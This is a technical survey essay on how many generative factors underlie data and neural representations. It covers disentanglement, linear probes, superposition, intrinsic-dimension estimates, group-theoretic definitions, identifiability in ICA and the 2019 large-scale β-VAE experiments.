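# How many generative factors underlie learned representations, and whether all of them can be recovered

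## Generative factors, representations and the case for recovering everything

A generative factor is a variable in the process that produced a piece of data, such as the position of an object in a photograph or the topic of a web page. A neural network normally receives pixels or words rather than these variables, and each of its layers turns them into a vector of numbers, which is the representation of that input at that layer. Since the early 2010s, one branch of machine learning has tried to train networks whose representations keep the factors separate, and researchers who study the internals of large language models have since taken up a closely related project. Both groups face the question of whether there are few enough factors to extract and understand them all, or whether people can recover only the ones they already know to look for.

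### The model x = f(z)

Researchers usually describe data as arising in two steps, as *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) does before questioning much of the work built on this description. First, a process draws a vector of factors z = (z₁, …, zₖ) from a probability distribution. Then it produces an observation x from z. The second step may also be random, in which case z determines only how likely each x is. In the simplest case it is deterministic, and x = f(z), where f is the mixing function. For a photograph, z might hold the positions of the objects and the lamp, and f would be the optics that turn them into pixels.

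The learner is given many examples of x, but not z or f, and computes a representation r(x). Usually x has far more coordinates than z. If f never sends two different settings of the factors to the same observation, then f has an inverse, and anyone who knows f can work out z from x. This does not guarantee that a learner can find the inverse from the data alone. The aim of disentanglement is to learn an r in which each coordinate follows one factor, so that changing z₁ alone changes only one coordinate of r(x).

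*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a set of toy images whose generative factors are all known. Each 64 × 64 pixel image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shape comes in 6 sizes and 40 orientations, at 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. The set contains every combination exactly once, without noise, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (The documentation counts colour as a sixth factor, but every shape is white, so only five vary.) Five numbers therefore determine all 4,096 pixels in an image. Much of the appeal of generative factors is that a few of them can describe a very large number of images. Using ten colours instead of one, for example, would multiply the number of images by ten but add only one varying factor. Matthey and colleagues meant the set as a "unit test", since anyone can compare the factors a model recovers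 with the ones used to make the images.

The list of five factors is complete only because the images are so simple. Locatello and colleagues made a variant whose background is a random patch of Munch's painting *The Scream* in a random shade. The five factors no longer determine the image, so a complete list would also have to include the patch and the shade.

Nobody has listed the generative factors for a corpus of web text. Some candidates are obvious (the language, the topic, the writer's mood, whether a quotation is still open), but it is hard to say where the list should end. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text, whether or not a model ever computes it. Their examples include whether the text is a question, whether it is about dogs and whether a number should come next.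 There are infinitely many such functions, so we need a further criterion to pick out the ones that matter. One way is to use the word "feature" only for properties of the input that a network encodes in its representation.

Text also differs from dSprites in that most of its properties are absent from nearly every page, whereas every dSprites image has a size and an orientation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Work on disentanglement has often assumed a small number of important variables, but Elhage and colleagues asked what happens if a great many rare features, each unimportant alone, matter a lot together.

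### Directions, probes and the linear representation hypothesis

A representation with d coordinates is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow that one can add to that point in larger or smaller amounts. The idea that an arrow can carry a meaning became prominent with word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same male-to-female arrow linked both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and shows that the evidence was patchy. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on tests of such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. Later work tested directions by intervening on them. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the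 language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a representation using only weighted sums. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) took the vector h at a given layer and fitted softmax(Wh + b) to known labels. The probe learns the weights W and b, softmax turns its scores into probabilities, and the network itself stays frozen. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block they measured. No layer can add information about the image, so the drop means that depth makes the category easier to read. In a small network for handwritten digits, random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2% even before training. Lee and colleagues also stress that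 a successful probe does not show whether later layers use the property. The most important limitation for a complete list of factors is that a probe needs labels, so it can find only properties that somebody has already thought of.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a representation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature: h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. Elhage and colleagues point out that the features may be very complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to vector is linear. The sum may even contain more features than h has coordinates, which is called superposition. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, since the days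 of the week lie on a circle in at least two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions. Lee and colleagues prefer to make the claim for one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset. The choice of feature matters. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, probes for telling black discs from white were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for telling the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%.

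Even when the weighted sum holds, the arrow that writes a feature into the vector can differ from the probe that reads it out. Garg and colleagues therefore split the hypothesis into linear representation (the sum) and linear accessibility (a linear probe recovers each xᵢ), and they illustrate the difference with features for "cat" and "happy". If the cat arrow is (1, 0) and the happy arrow is (1, 1), a text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has the representation 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). Reading along the cat arrow gives 5 instead of 2, because happy contributes 3. The probe (1, −1) gives the correct strength, 5 − 3 = 2. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If one changes the coordinates of the space with an invertible matrix A, an arrow v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose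 of A, times w) to give the same reading. Software stores both as d numbers, so they are easy to confuse. Anyone who promises a full list of a network's directions should therefore state which kind the list contains.

### Two aims

The advice to recover every factor comes from Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), who argued in *Representation Learning* that the safest course is to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. They preferred this to training features that ignore whatever the task does not need, because it is often hard to determine in advance which variations will be relevant, and one representation may have to serve several tasks with different needs. They left open what training objective would achieve this. If some information had to be discarded, they suggested starting with the directions of variation least represented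 in the training data. That is reasonable if the goal is good prediction on average, but less suitable for finding a behaviour that a model shows once in a million inputs.

*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) made a stronger claim, that separating out the underlying factors would almost solve the learning problem. It also defined disentanglement more loosely than one coordinate per factor. A representation is disentangled if a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can predict the factors from it, ideally using only a few of its elements. By this definition, a linear probe is close to a test of disentanglement.

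A decade later, Elhage and colleagues took up the same goal for safety reasons. They wanted to enumerate every feature of a model because a complete list would support claims about all of its features, and so offer some protection against dangers that nobody had thought to test for. They hoped to show, for instance, that no feature for deception takes part in certain computations. They did not expect the simpler result that a model has no such feature, since a model that represents the world will also represent deceit.

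Partial recovery seeks only the concepts that someone cares about, where a concept is a property that a person can name and check. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same equation, X = f(Z), but does not try to reconstruct all of f and Z. A simple concept such as redness is a direction a in the space of Z, and the images that are red to degree b are those for which the weighted sum ⟨a, Z⟩ equals b. The learner has to recover this sum but not the rest of f and Z. A dSprites example from *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) shows how a concept can differ from a factor. The useful concept combines shape with horizontal position if the task is to detect a heart on the left, and shape with vertical position if the task is to detect a heart in the top half. The factors behind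 the images are the same for both tasks.

Both aims have supporters among people who work on language model safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that wants tools now for monitoring, steering or erasing particular things, without a complete account of the model, and another that wants a complete causal account even if that takes great resources.

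### The argument for full recovery

Locatello and colleagues set out to examine the belief that a few explanatory factors generate real-world data and that algorithms can recover these factors without labels. If people must also be able to understand the recovered factors, the case for recovering all of them rests on five premises.

1. There is a fact about what the factors are. This fails if several different lists describe the same data equally well and only convenience favours one of them.
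2. The factors are few enough to list. This fails if the list keeps growing as one collects more data or looks more closely, or if it ends somewhere far beyond what anyone could go through.
3. The available data determine the factors, a property called identifiability, which allows for harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. This fails if a different set of factors, mixed in a different way, would have produced exactly the same data.
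4. A feasible method finds them. This fails if every method that would work needs more computation, examples or labels than anyone can supply.
5. People can understand the result. This fails if some of the factors match nothing that a person can name and check.

The first two hold by construction for dSprites, and the last is hardly in doubt, since a programmer chose and named the factors. All five are open questions for web text.

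A second version of the argument concerns the features that a trained model encodes rather than the factors behind its data. The two can differ, because a network can ignore a factor that does not help with its task, and it can encode a property, such as "heart on the left", that was never a separate variable in the process that made the images. The evidence also differs. A researcher with access to the model can record every activation and alter it to see what changes, but cannot observe or alter the process that produced the web. A success or failure in one version therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

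Partial recovery requires weaker premises. The data must still determine the chosen concepts, and some method must find them, but the number of other factors matters much less. Whoever chose the concepts also presumably understands them. Rajendran and colleagues drop the first premise, that Z is the mechanism that really generated the data.

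## What counts as one factor

To check whether the factors are few enough to list, we must first decide what counts as one factor. Researchers have used at least four units, which give different totals even for dSprites. The dataset has five independent variables: shape, size, angle, horizontal position and vertical position. If we fill in the gaps between the sampled sizes, angles and positions, the images form three surfaces, one for each shape. Each has four dimensions, because shape cannot vary by small amounts. Counting yes-or-no properties, such as "is a heart" or "is in the leftmost column", gives 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113, of which exactly five hold for any one image. If we count kinds of change, movement across the image can be treated as one kind or as two, horizontal and vertical.

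### Statistically independent variables

Variables z₁, …, zₖ are statistically independent if their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(zₖ), so knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. Disentanglement originally meant isolating such variables, as Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) recount in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*.

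Height and weight cannot both be factors in this sense, because they are correlated. One could keep height and replace weight with a person's weight percentile among people of the same height, which is independent of height by construction. One could also keep weight and replace height with a percentile among people of the same weight. Both descriptions have two factors, but the factors differ. The correlation also depends on the dataset. In a dataset built like dSprites, with one drawing for every combination of height and weight, the two would be independent.

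Categories and objects also make factors hard to count. "Dog" and "poodle" are not independent, since every poodle is a dog. A single variable for breed, with "not a dog" as one of its values, avoids this but combines hundreds of properties into one factor. And if a scene may hold any number of objects, there is no fixed list of factors z₁, …, zₖ, because the position of the third object does not exist in a scene with two.

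Even independent factors can interact in the image. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, considered an object whose hue and width s vary independently against a black background. A small change of hue alters every pixel of the object, and its effect (the distance between the old and new pixel vectors) grows in proportion to s. A small change of width alters only a thin band at the edge, so its effect grows as √s. The ratio of hue's effect to width's therefore grows as √s, and is twice as large for an object four times as wide. No fixed choice of units for hue and width can remove this dependence on width. This matters because some proofs that factors are recoverable assume that equal steps in any factor change the image equally.

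### Dimensions of the surface

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements along the surface on which the data lie. At a point x, it is the limit of log μ(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero, where μ(r) is the share of the data within distance r of x. Halving a small radius keeps about half of the nearby data if they lie along a line, a quarter if they lie on a sheet, and 1/2ᵈ in d dimensions.

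Correlated factors still count as separate dimensions, so height and weight give two unless one exactly determines the other. Orientation gives one dimension, as does a quantity with two ends, because a short piece of a circle looks like a short piece of a line. Whether a dog is a poodle adds no dimension, although poodles may lie on a surface of their own. The number of objects can change the dimension, since three discs that move freely in a picture give six dimensions and five give ten. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) allows for such cases with a local intrinsic dimension, which is the dimension of the surface that contains a given point. Under this definition, a dataset of scenes with different numbers of discs has a different dimension for each number.

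Most estimates of intrinsic dimension rely on distances to nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional space, a point's tenth-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than its fifth, because most of a ball's volume is close to its surface. A common estimate is the reciprocal of the average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over all j below k, where Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method with k between 3 and 20. They obtained 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 13 to 26 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each consist of 150,528 numbers. As a check, they used a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture of a dog. When they let only ten of those numbers vary, the estimates were close to ten.

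These figures now look much too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports dimensions of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, estimated using diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images. Such a network moves a slightly noisy image back towards the surface, so its corrections show which directions lead off the surface. The number of remaining directions gives the dimension.

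Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found a more basic problem with nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension inside networks. They proved that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, a condition they argue almost all architectures meet. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of image classifiers and of the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The estimates are therefore unreliable even for comparing layers, which has been their main use in research.

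*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives peak dimension estimates of about 19 to 22 for six language models whose representations have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives estimates of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Strictly speaking, the true dimension is zero, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, and any finite set of points has dimension zero. The estimates can only describe the shape of the cloud of points at some scale.

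The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared the estimated dimension of nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher estimate when the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, but prepositions had the higher estimate when it contained 25 words of each kind and 400 occurrences of each word.

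The reason is that different occurrences of the same word have similar representations. Suppose 10,000 samples cover n words equally, so that each word occurs m = 10,000/n times, and the estimate compares the distances to the 64th and 128th nearest neighbours. If m is well above 128, both neighbours are usually the same word in other contexts, and the estimate measures how much context changes a word's representation. If m is 64 or less, both neighbours must be other words, and the estimate measures the spread of the vocabulary. As n increases, the shift from the first case to the second begins at n = 10,000/128, or about 78 words. Osman and colleagues confirmed this rule at six scales. An estimated dimension of 20 for "language" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample and the scale.

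### Groups of transformations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed counting each independent kind of change to a scene as one factor. They treated the changes as a group G, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a picture. Suppose that G is a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ, meaning that every change combines exactly one change from each Gᵢ, and that changes from different Gᵢ have the same result in either order. Each Gᵢ is then one factor.

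A representation f(w) of a scene w is disentangled if it meets two conditions. First, every change g to the scene has a matching change to the representation, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w). Second, the representation splits into n parts, and the changes in each Gᵢ alter only part i. This definition does not depend on correlation, so weight is a separate factor from height if something can change weight without changing height, however rarely that happens.

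Higgins and colleagues illustrate the definition with an object on a small grid. The object can move horizontally, move vertically, or step through a ring of hues, which makes three factors. When it leaves the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. One disentangled representation gives each factor its own circle and uses two real coordinates for each, or six in total.

Rotation in three dimensions shows the reverse mismatch, since the group of rotations has three dimensions but counts as a single factor because it does not split. Rotations around different axes can't be separate factors because their order matters. Turning a book by 90° around one axis and then around another leaves it in a different orientation from the same two turns in the opposite order.

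Orientation in a flat picture also needs more than one coordinate. A single continuous coordinate for the angle of a clock hand would have to return to its starting value after a full turn, so it would pass through the values in between at least twice and give different angles the same number. A coordinate that gives every angle its own number has to jump somewhere, such as from 359 to 0. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) changes continuously and is different for every angle. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams observed the problem in a β-VAE, a standard network for learning disentangled representations. Changing its hue coordinate covered only part of the colour circle, and which part depended on the starting image, although the model scored well overall. Their own method covered the full circle, but they had to supply the circular shape in advance.

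Symmetrical objects cause a harder problem, even with two coordinates for the angle. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no encoder can tell from the image which of the two angles is correct. If one corner has a tiny nick, the images before and after the turn are different but almost identical, and a disentangled representation has to assign them angles 90° apart. The encoder's output must therefore change abruptly near every symmetrical image, but most neural networks compute continuous functions. Bouchacourt and colleagues proved that, for any finite group of transformations, no continuous encoder can put the transformation and the identity of every possible image in separate parts of a representation.

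The experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues agree with the theorem. Several standard models mostly separated rotation from shape when every image was a handwritten 4, but failed when the images included all ten digits. A model that received the rotation angles during training still failed on many of 2,000 simple shapes. The researchers suggest assigning each factor an operation that may change the whole vector, rather than a separate part of the vector. We can then still count the factors, but we cannot identify which coordinates hold each one.

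Some changes do not form a group. Turning an object may hide part of it, and the new image alone lacks the information needed to undo the turn. Removing an object is possible only when the scene contains one, so scenes with varying numbers of objects do not fit the definition neatly. There is also no obvious transformation that turns a poodle into a beagle and can be sensibly applied to a table.

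Where there is a group, it may split in several ways. Position on the grid can be one factor or two. A ring of six hues can split into a cycle of two and a cycle of three, since advancing both by one step at a time visits all six pairs. Higgins and colleagues give a cycle of four as an example, but it does not split, because two cycles of two return to the start after two steps. Some splits mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a "natural" decomposition, and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and seeing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary. A fixed collection of images or web pages does not allow it.

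### Sparsely active properties

Work on superposition usually counts properties that are absent from most inputs, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each property as a number that is nonzero for a given input with only a small probability p. The layer stores these numbers as the weights in a sum of directions.

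A list of such properties can contain both "dog" and "poodle", or it can contain every breed and leave out "dog". The total depends on how finely we divide the categories, and a version of this problem, called feature splitting, occurs in sparse autoencoders. Orientation is not sparse, since every object in a picture has one. We can make it sparse by dividing the circle into intervals, but the number of properties then depends on the width of the intervals, with 36 at ten degrees each or 360 at one degree each. One list can describe any number of objects, but it doesn't record which property belongs to which object. For example, "black", "white", "dog" and "cat" describe both a black dog with a white cat and a white dog with a black cat.

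Counts in this unit can reach the millions for models whose estimated intrinsic dimension is about 20, without contradiction. Suppose that a layer has a million features and that 20 of them are active on each input. If no feature switches on or off, the representation can change only as those 20 features vary in strength, so it stays on a surface of at most 20 dimensions. An input with a different set of active features lies on another surface, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 20 features from a million. Intrinsic dimension is therefore closer to the number of features active at once than to the total number of features. It can be even lower, for example if some features are always either fully on or fully off. Even if the intrinsic dimension were known to be exactly 20, the total could be a thousand features or a billion.

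### Weekdays on a circle

A feature can also need more than one direction, as the weekday circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B suggest. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a vector of one or more numbers to the inputs on which it is active. A two-dimensional feature is irreducible, and so counts as one unit, if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place are the paper's example of a feature that splits into independent parts. "Breed of dog" also splits, because each breed can have its own coordinate and only one is active at a time. Points around a circle can't be split in either way, because each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

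Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training penalises using several directions at once, so an autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions instead of two perpendicular ones. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the representations from one group at a time, and examined the results in two dimensions. Besides the weekday circles, they found circles in calendar order for the months in both models and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, those for the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a measure of irreducibility.

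To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 completed only 8 and 10, although it also has the circles. In the two larger models, the researchers then moved the representation of the day or month to another point on its circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the whole representation of the other day or month. This is good evidence that the circle functions as a unit in these models, but it may be unusual, because the search found few other multi-dimensional features that people could interpret. Engels and colleagues were unsure why.

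It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the representation towards Tuesday, suggesting that positions between the days represent times of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3° around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of a similar size. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally strong push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

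In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the preceding words caused a shift common to the representations of all seven days of the week. With that shift subtracted, the days formed seven separate clusters. The days thus seem to be seven states in a circular order. They can be counted as seven sparse properties, two linear dimensions, or one cyclic group, which cannot be split into smaller factors because seven is prime. Colour, which varies continuously, might behave differently.

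### Data, network and describer

Some of these counts are facts about the data. Given a dataset and a list of variables, we can test whether the variables are independent, and the dimension of the surface at a stated scale does not depend on how we name the variables. Both independence and dimension can change if someone collects the data differently, as with the artist's drawings of every height and weight.

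Other counts are facts about a network. Only experiments on Mistral 7B could show that it places the days of the week on a circle and uses the circle to add days. Another network trained on the same text could store the days as seven unrelated directions, or store a circle and make little use of it, as GPT-2 seems to do.

Whoever describes the factors decides whether position is one factor or two, how many intervals to cut a circle into, and whether a list of breeds should also include "dog". The task may guide these decisions, as it did when Sinha and colleagues built the concept "heart on the left" from two dSprites factors. A list of sparse properties usually depends on the text, the model, and the person writing the list. The text determines how often French appears, the model determines whether there is a direction for French, and the writer decides whether Canadian French gets its own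 entry, at least until someone shows that the model treats it separately.

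## Why data alone do not determine the factors

Recovering all the factors is possible only if the data determine them. The data x may not do so, even when they were generated from a few factors z. Statisticians knew this long before anyone trained networks to disentangle images.

### Identifiability

A statistical model has unknown parameters θ, which here are the mixing function and the distribution of the factors. Each value of θ gives a probability distribution P(x | θ) over observations. The model is identifiable if no two values of θ give the same distribution, meaning that P(x | θ₁) = P(x | θ₂) for all x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

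*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a computer that simulates a coin. The computer draws a hidden number from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two. A better algorithm would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the fitting method.

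Researchers do not expect to recover factors in this strict sense, because the data do not fix their order, sign or scale. For example, one can double a factor and halve its effect on x without changing the data. If the mixing is nonlinear, one can also replace a factor with any invertible function of itself, such as size with the logarithm of size. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) points out that independence cannot rule this out, because applying a function to each of several independent variables leaves them independent. These changes are harmless, as none of them mixes two factors into one coordinate. Researchers usually call factors identifiable if the data determine them up to such changes.

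### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding the statistically independent factors behind a mixture. In the linear version, the observed data are x = Az, where z contains the factors and A is an unknown invertible matrix. The standard illustration is recovering the voices at a party from several microphones, each of which records a different weighted sum of them. The factors can be recovered, up to order, scale and sign, as long as at most one of them has a normal distribution.

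To see why normal factors cause trouble, let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Now rotate the point by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Rotation preserves distance from the origin, so the joint density is unchanged and ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are also independent standard normal variables, even though each is an equal blend of z₁ and z₂. Someone who sees only x cannot tell whether A mixed the original pair or a rotated version of A mixed the new pair. The same ambiguity arises for any other rotation angle.

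Suppose instead that z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1. The points (z₁, z₂) fill a square, and after the rotation they fill a diamond. When ẑ₁ takes its largest value, √2, the point is at a corner of the diamond and ẑ₂ must be 0. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, so the rotation can be detected.

Hyvärinen and colleagues use second derivatives in their general proof. If variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions, one for each variable, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. Suppose this matrix is diagonal both for z and for a rotated version of z. A diagonal matrix with distinct diagonal entries is diagonal in only one set of axes, apart from their order and sign, so the rotation can only reorder the factors or flip their signs. For standard normal variables, the diagonal entries are all equal, so the matrix is diagonal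 in every set of axes.

This theorem does not apply directly to a language model's features, although the linear representation hypothesis also describes a linear mixture. The theorem assumes as many factors as observed coordinates, and superposition means that there are more factors than coordinates.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Optics map the positions of objects to pixels nonlinearly. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and showed how to construct families of them.

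If we replace a person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height, then height and the percentile are independent, and together they determine height and weight exactly. The basic method dates from work by Georges Darmois in the early 1950s, and it doesn't have to start from height. We could instead take the sum of a person's height in centimetres and weight in kilograms, together with their weight percentile among people with the same sum. These two numbers are also independent and determine height and weight exactly. Since we can start from almost any function of the data, independence hardly narrows down the factors. Gresele and colleagues add that the method yields independent variables even if the true factors are dependent.

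Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement. If z has at least two factors, and they are independent and vary continuously, then there are infinitely many invertible maps T such that T(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of T(z) depends on every factor (almost everywhere).

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The results are independent and uniform.
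2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each coordinate, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The coordinates are now independent standard normal variables.
3. Rotate the vector, using an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries so that every new coordinate contains some of every old one. As in the linear case, the new coordinates are still independent and standard normal.
4. Apply Φ to each coordinate, which makes them uniform again.
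5. Convert each uniform coordinate back to the original distribution of the corresponding factor.

Suppose the factors are an object's horizontal and vertical positions, both uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees. The position (0.84, 0.50) becomes (0.99, 0) in step 2, (0.70, 0.70) in step 3 and (0.76, 0.76) in step 4. If the object moves horizontally to (0.50, 0.50), both new factors fall from 0.76 to 0.50, even though its vertical position hasn't changed.

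If f is the true mixing function, then the factors ẑ = T(z) with the mixing function f(T⁻¹(ẑ)) produce the same images with the same probabilities. A representation with one coordinate for each factor in z is therefore completely entangled with respect to ẑ, and the data give no basis for choosing z over ẑ. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), contrasts this with learning from labels, where even copying the label of the nearest examples converges to the right answer with enough data. It also explains that the theorem goes beyond the 1999 result by allowing the step from z to x to be random, allowing x to have more coordinates than z, and showing that the alternative factors are completely entangled with the true ones.

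The theorem covers continuous factors, but independence does not identify discrete factors either. Suppose we assign the 737,280 images of dSprites, in any order, to the cells of a 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 table. The five coordinates are independent, because each cell holds exactly one image, and together they determine the image. Independence alone therefore cannot distinguish them from shape, size, orientation and the two positions. It does not even determine the number of factors, since 737,280 is also the product of fourteen 2s, two 3s and a 5, which gives a table with 17 coordinates. With continuous factors, by contrast, a smooth invertible map preserves their number.

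### β-VAE and its successors

While this theory was developing, other researchers were building networks that seemed to disentangle images without any labels. Most were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each of a few coordinates. The program then draws a random value for each coordinate from the corresponding normal distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these values. Training maximises

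E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image x, p(z) is a fixed distribution (usually independent standard normals), and KL measures how far apart the two are. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE, introduced in 2017, uses a larger β, which limits how much information the coordinates can carry. Researchers hoped that, with so little capacity, the most efficient encoding would give each factor its own coordinate. The AnnealedVAE variant starts with a tight limit and gradually relaxes it so that the network can learn the factors one at a time, starting with those that matter most for rebuilding the image.

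A larger β also makes the rebuilt images worse, because it penalises the information that z carries about x. Averaged over all images, the KL term is the sum of this information and the distance between p(z) and the overall distribution q(z) of the coordinates. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE therefore leave β at 1 and add a separate penalty on the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…), which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. Two versions of DIP-VAE instead push the covariances between coordinates towards zero.

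The components of T(z) are exactly as independent as those of z, so none of these penalties can favour the true factors over the scrambled ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that with a standard normal p(z), the factors also can't be distinguished from rotated versions of them, as in the linear case. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) attributes the failure to using the same p(z) for all the data, and avoids it by letting the distribution depend on an additional observed variable. If the original methods worked without such a variable, something other than independence had to be responsible.

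### The experiments of 2019

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test six methods, each at six penalty strengths on seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. All the networks had the same architecture and ten coordinates. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it, and one set each of pictures of cars, toys and simple solids. The researchers scored the results with six published metrics. One, for example, measures how much more information about each factor the most informative coordinate carries than the second most informative.

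Method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than runs with a good one.

This would matter less if users could train many models and keep the best, but all six metrics need the true factors, which nobody has for a new dataset. Locatello and colleagues looked for measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilds images, and found no clear relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing the setting that scored best on one dataset and using it on another. The resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the metric also changed. This test covered only the choice of settings and gave no way to identify which random seeds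 produce good models.

Stronger penalties made the dimensions of the encoder's random samples less correlated, but they generally made those of the means more correlated, and users normally take the means as the representation. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises correlations between the means directly. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight datasets, with the same conclusions.

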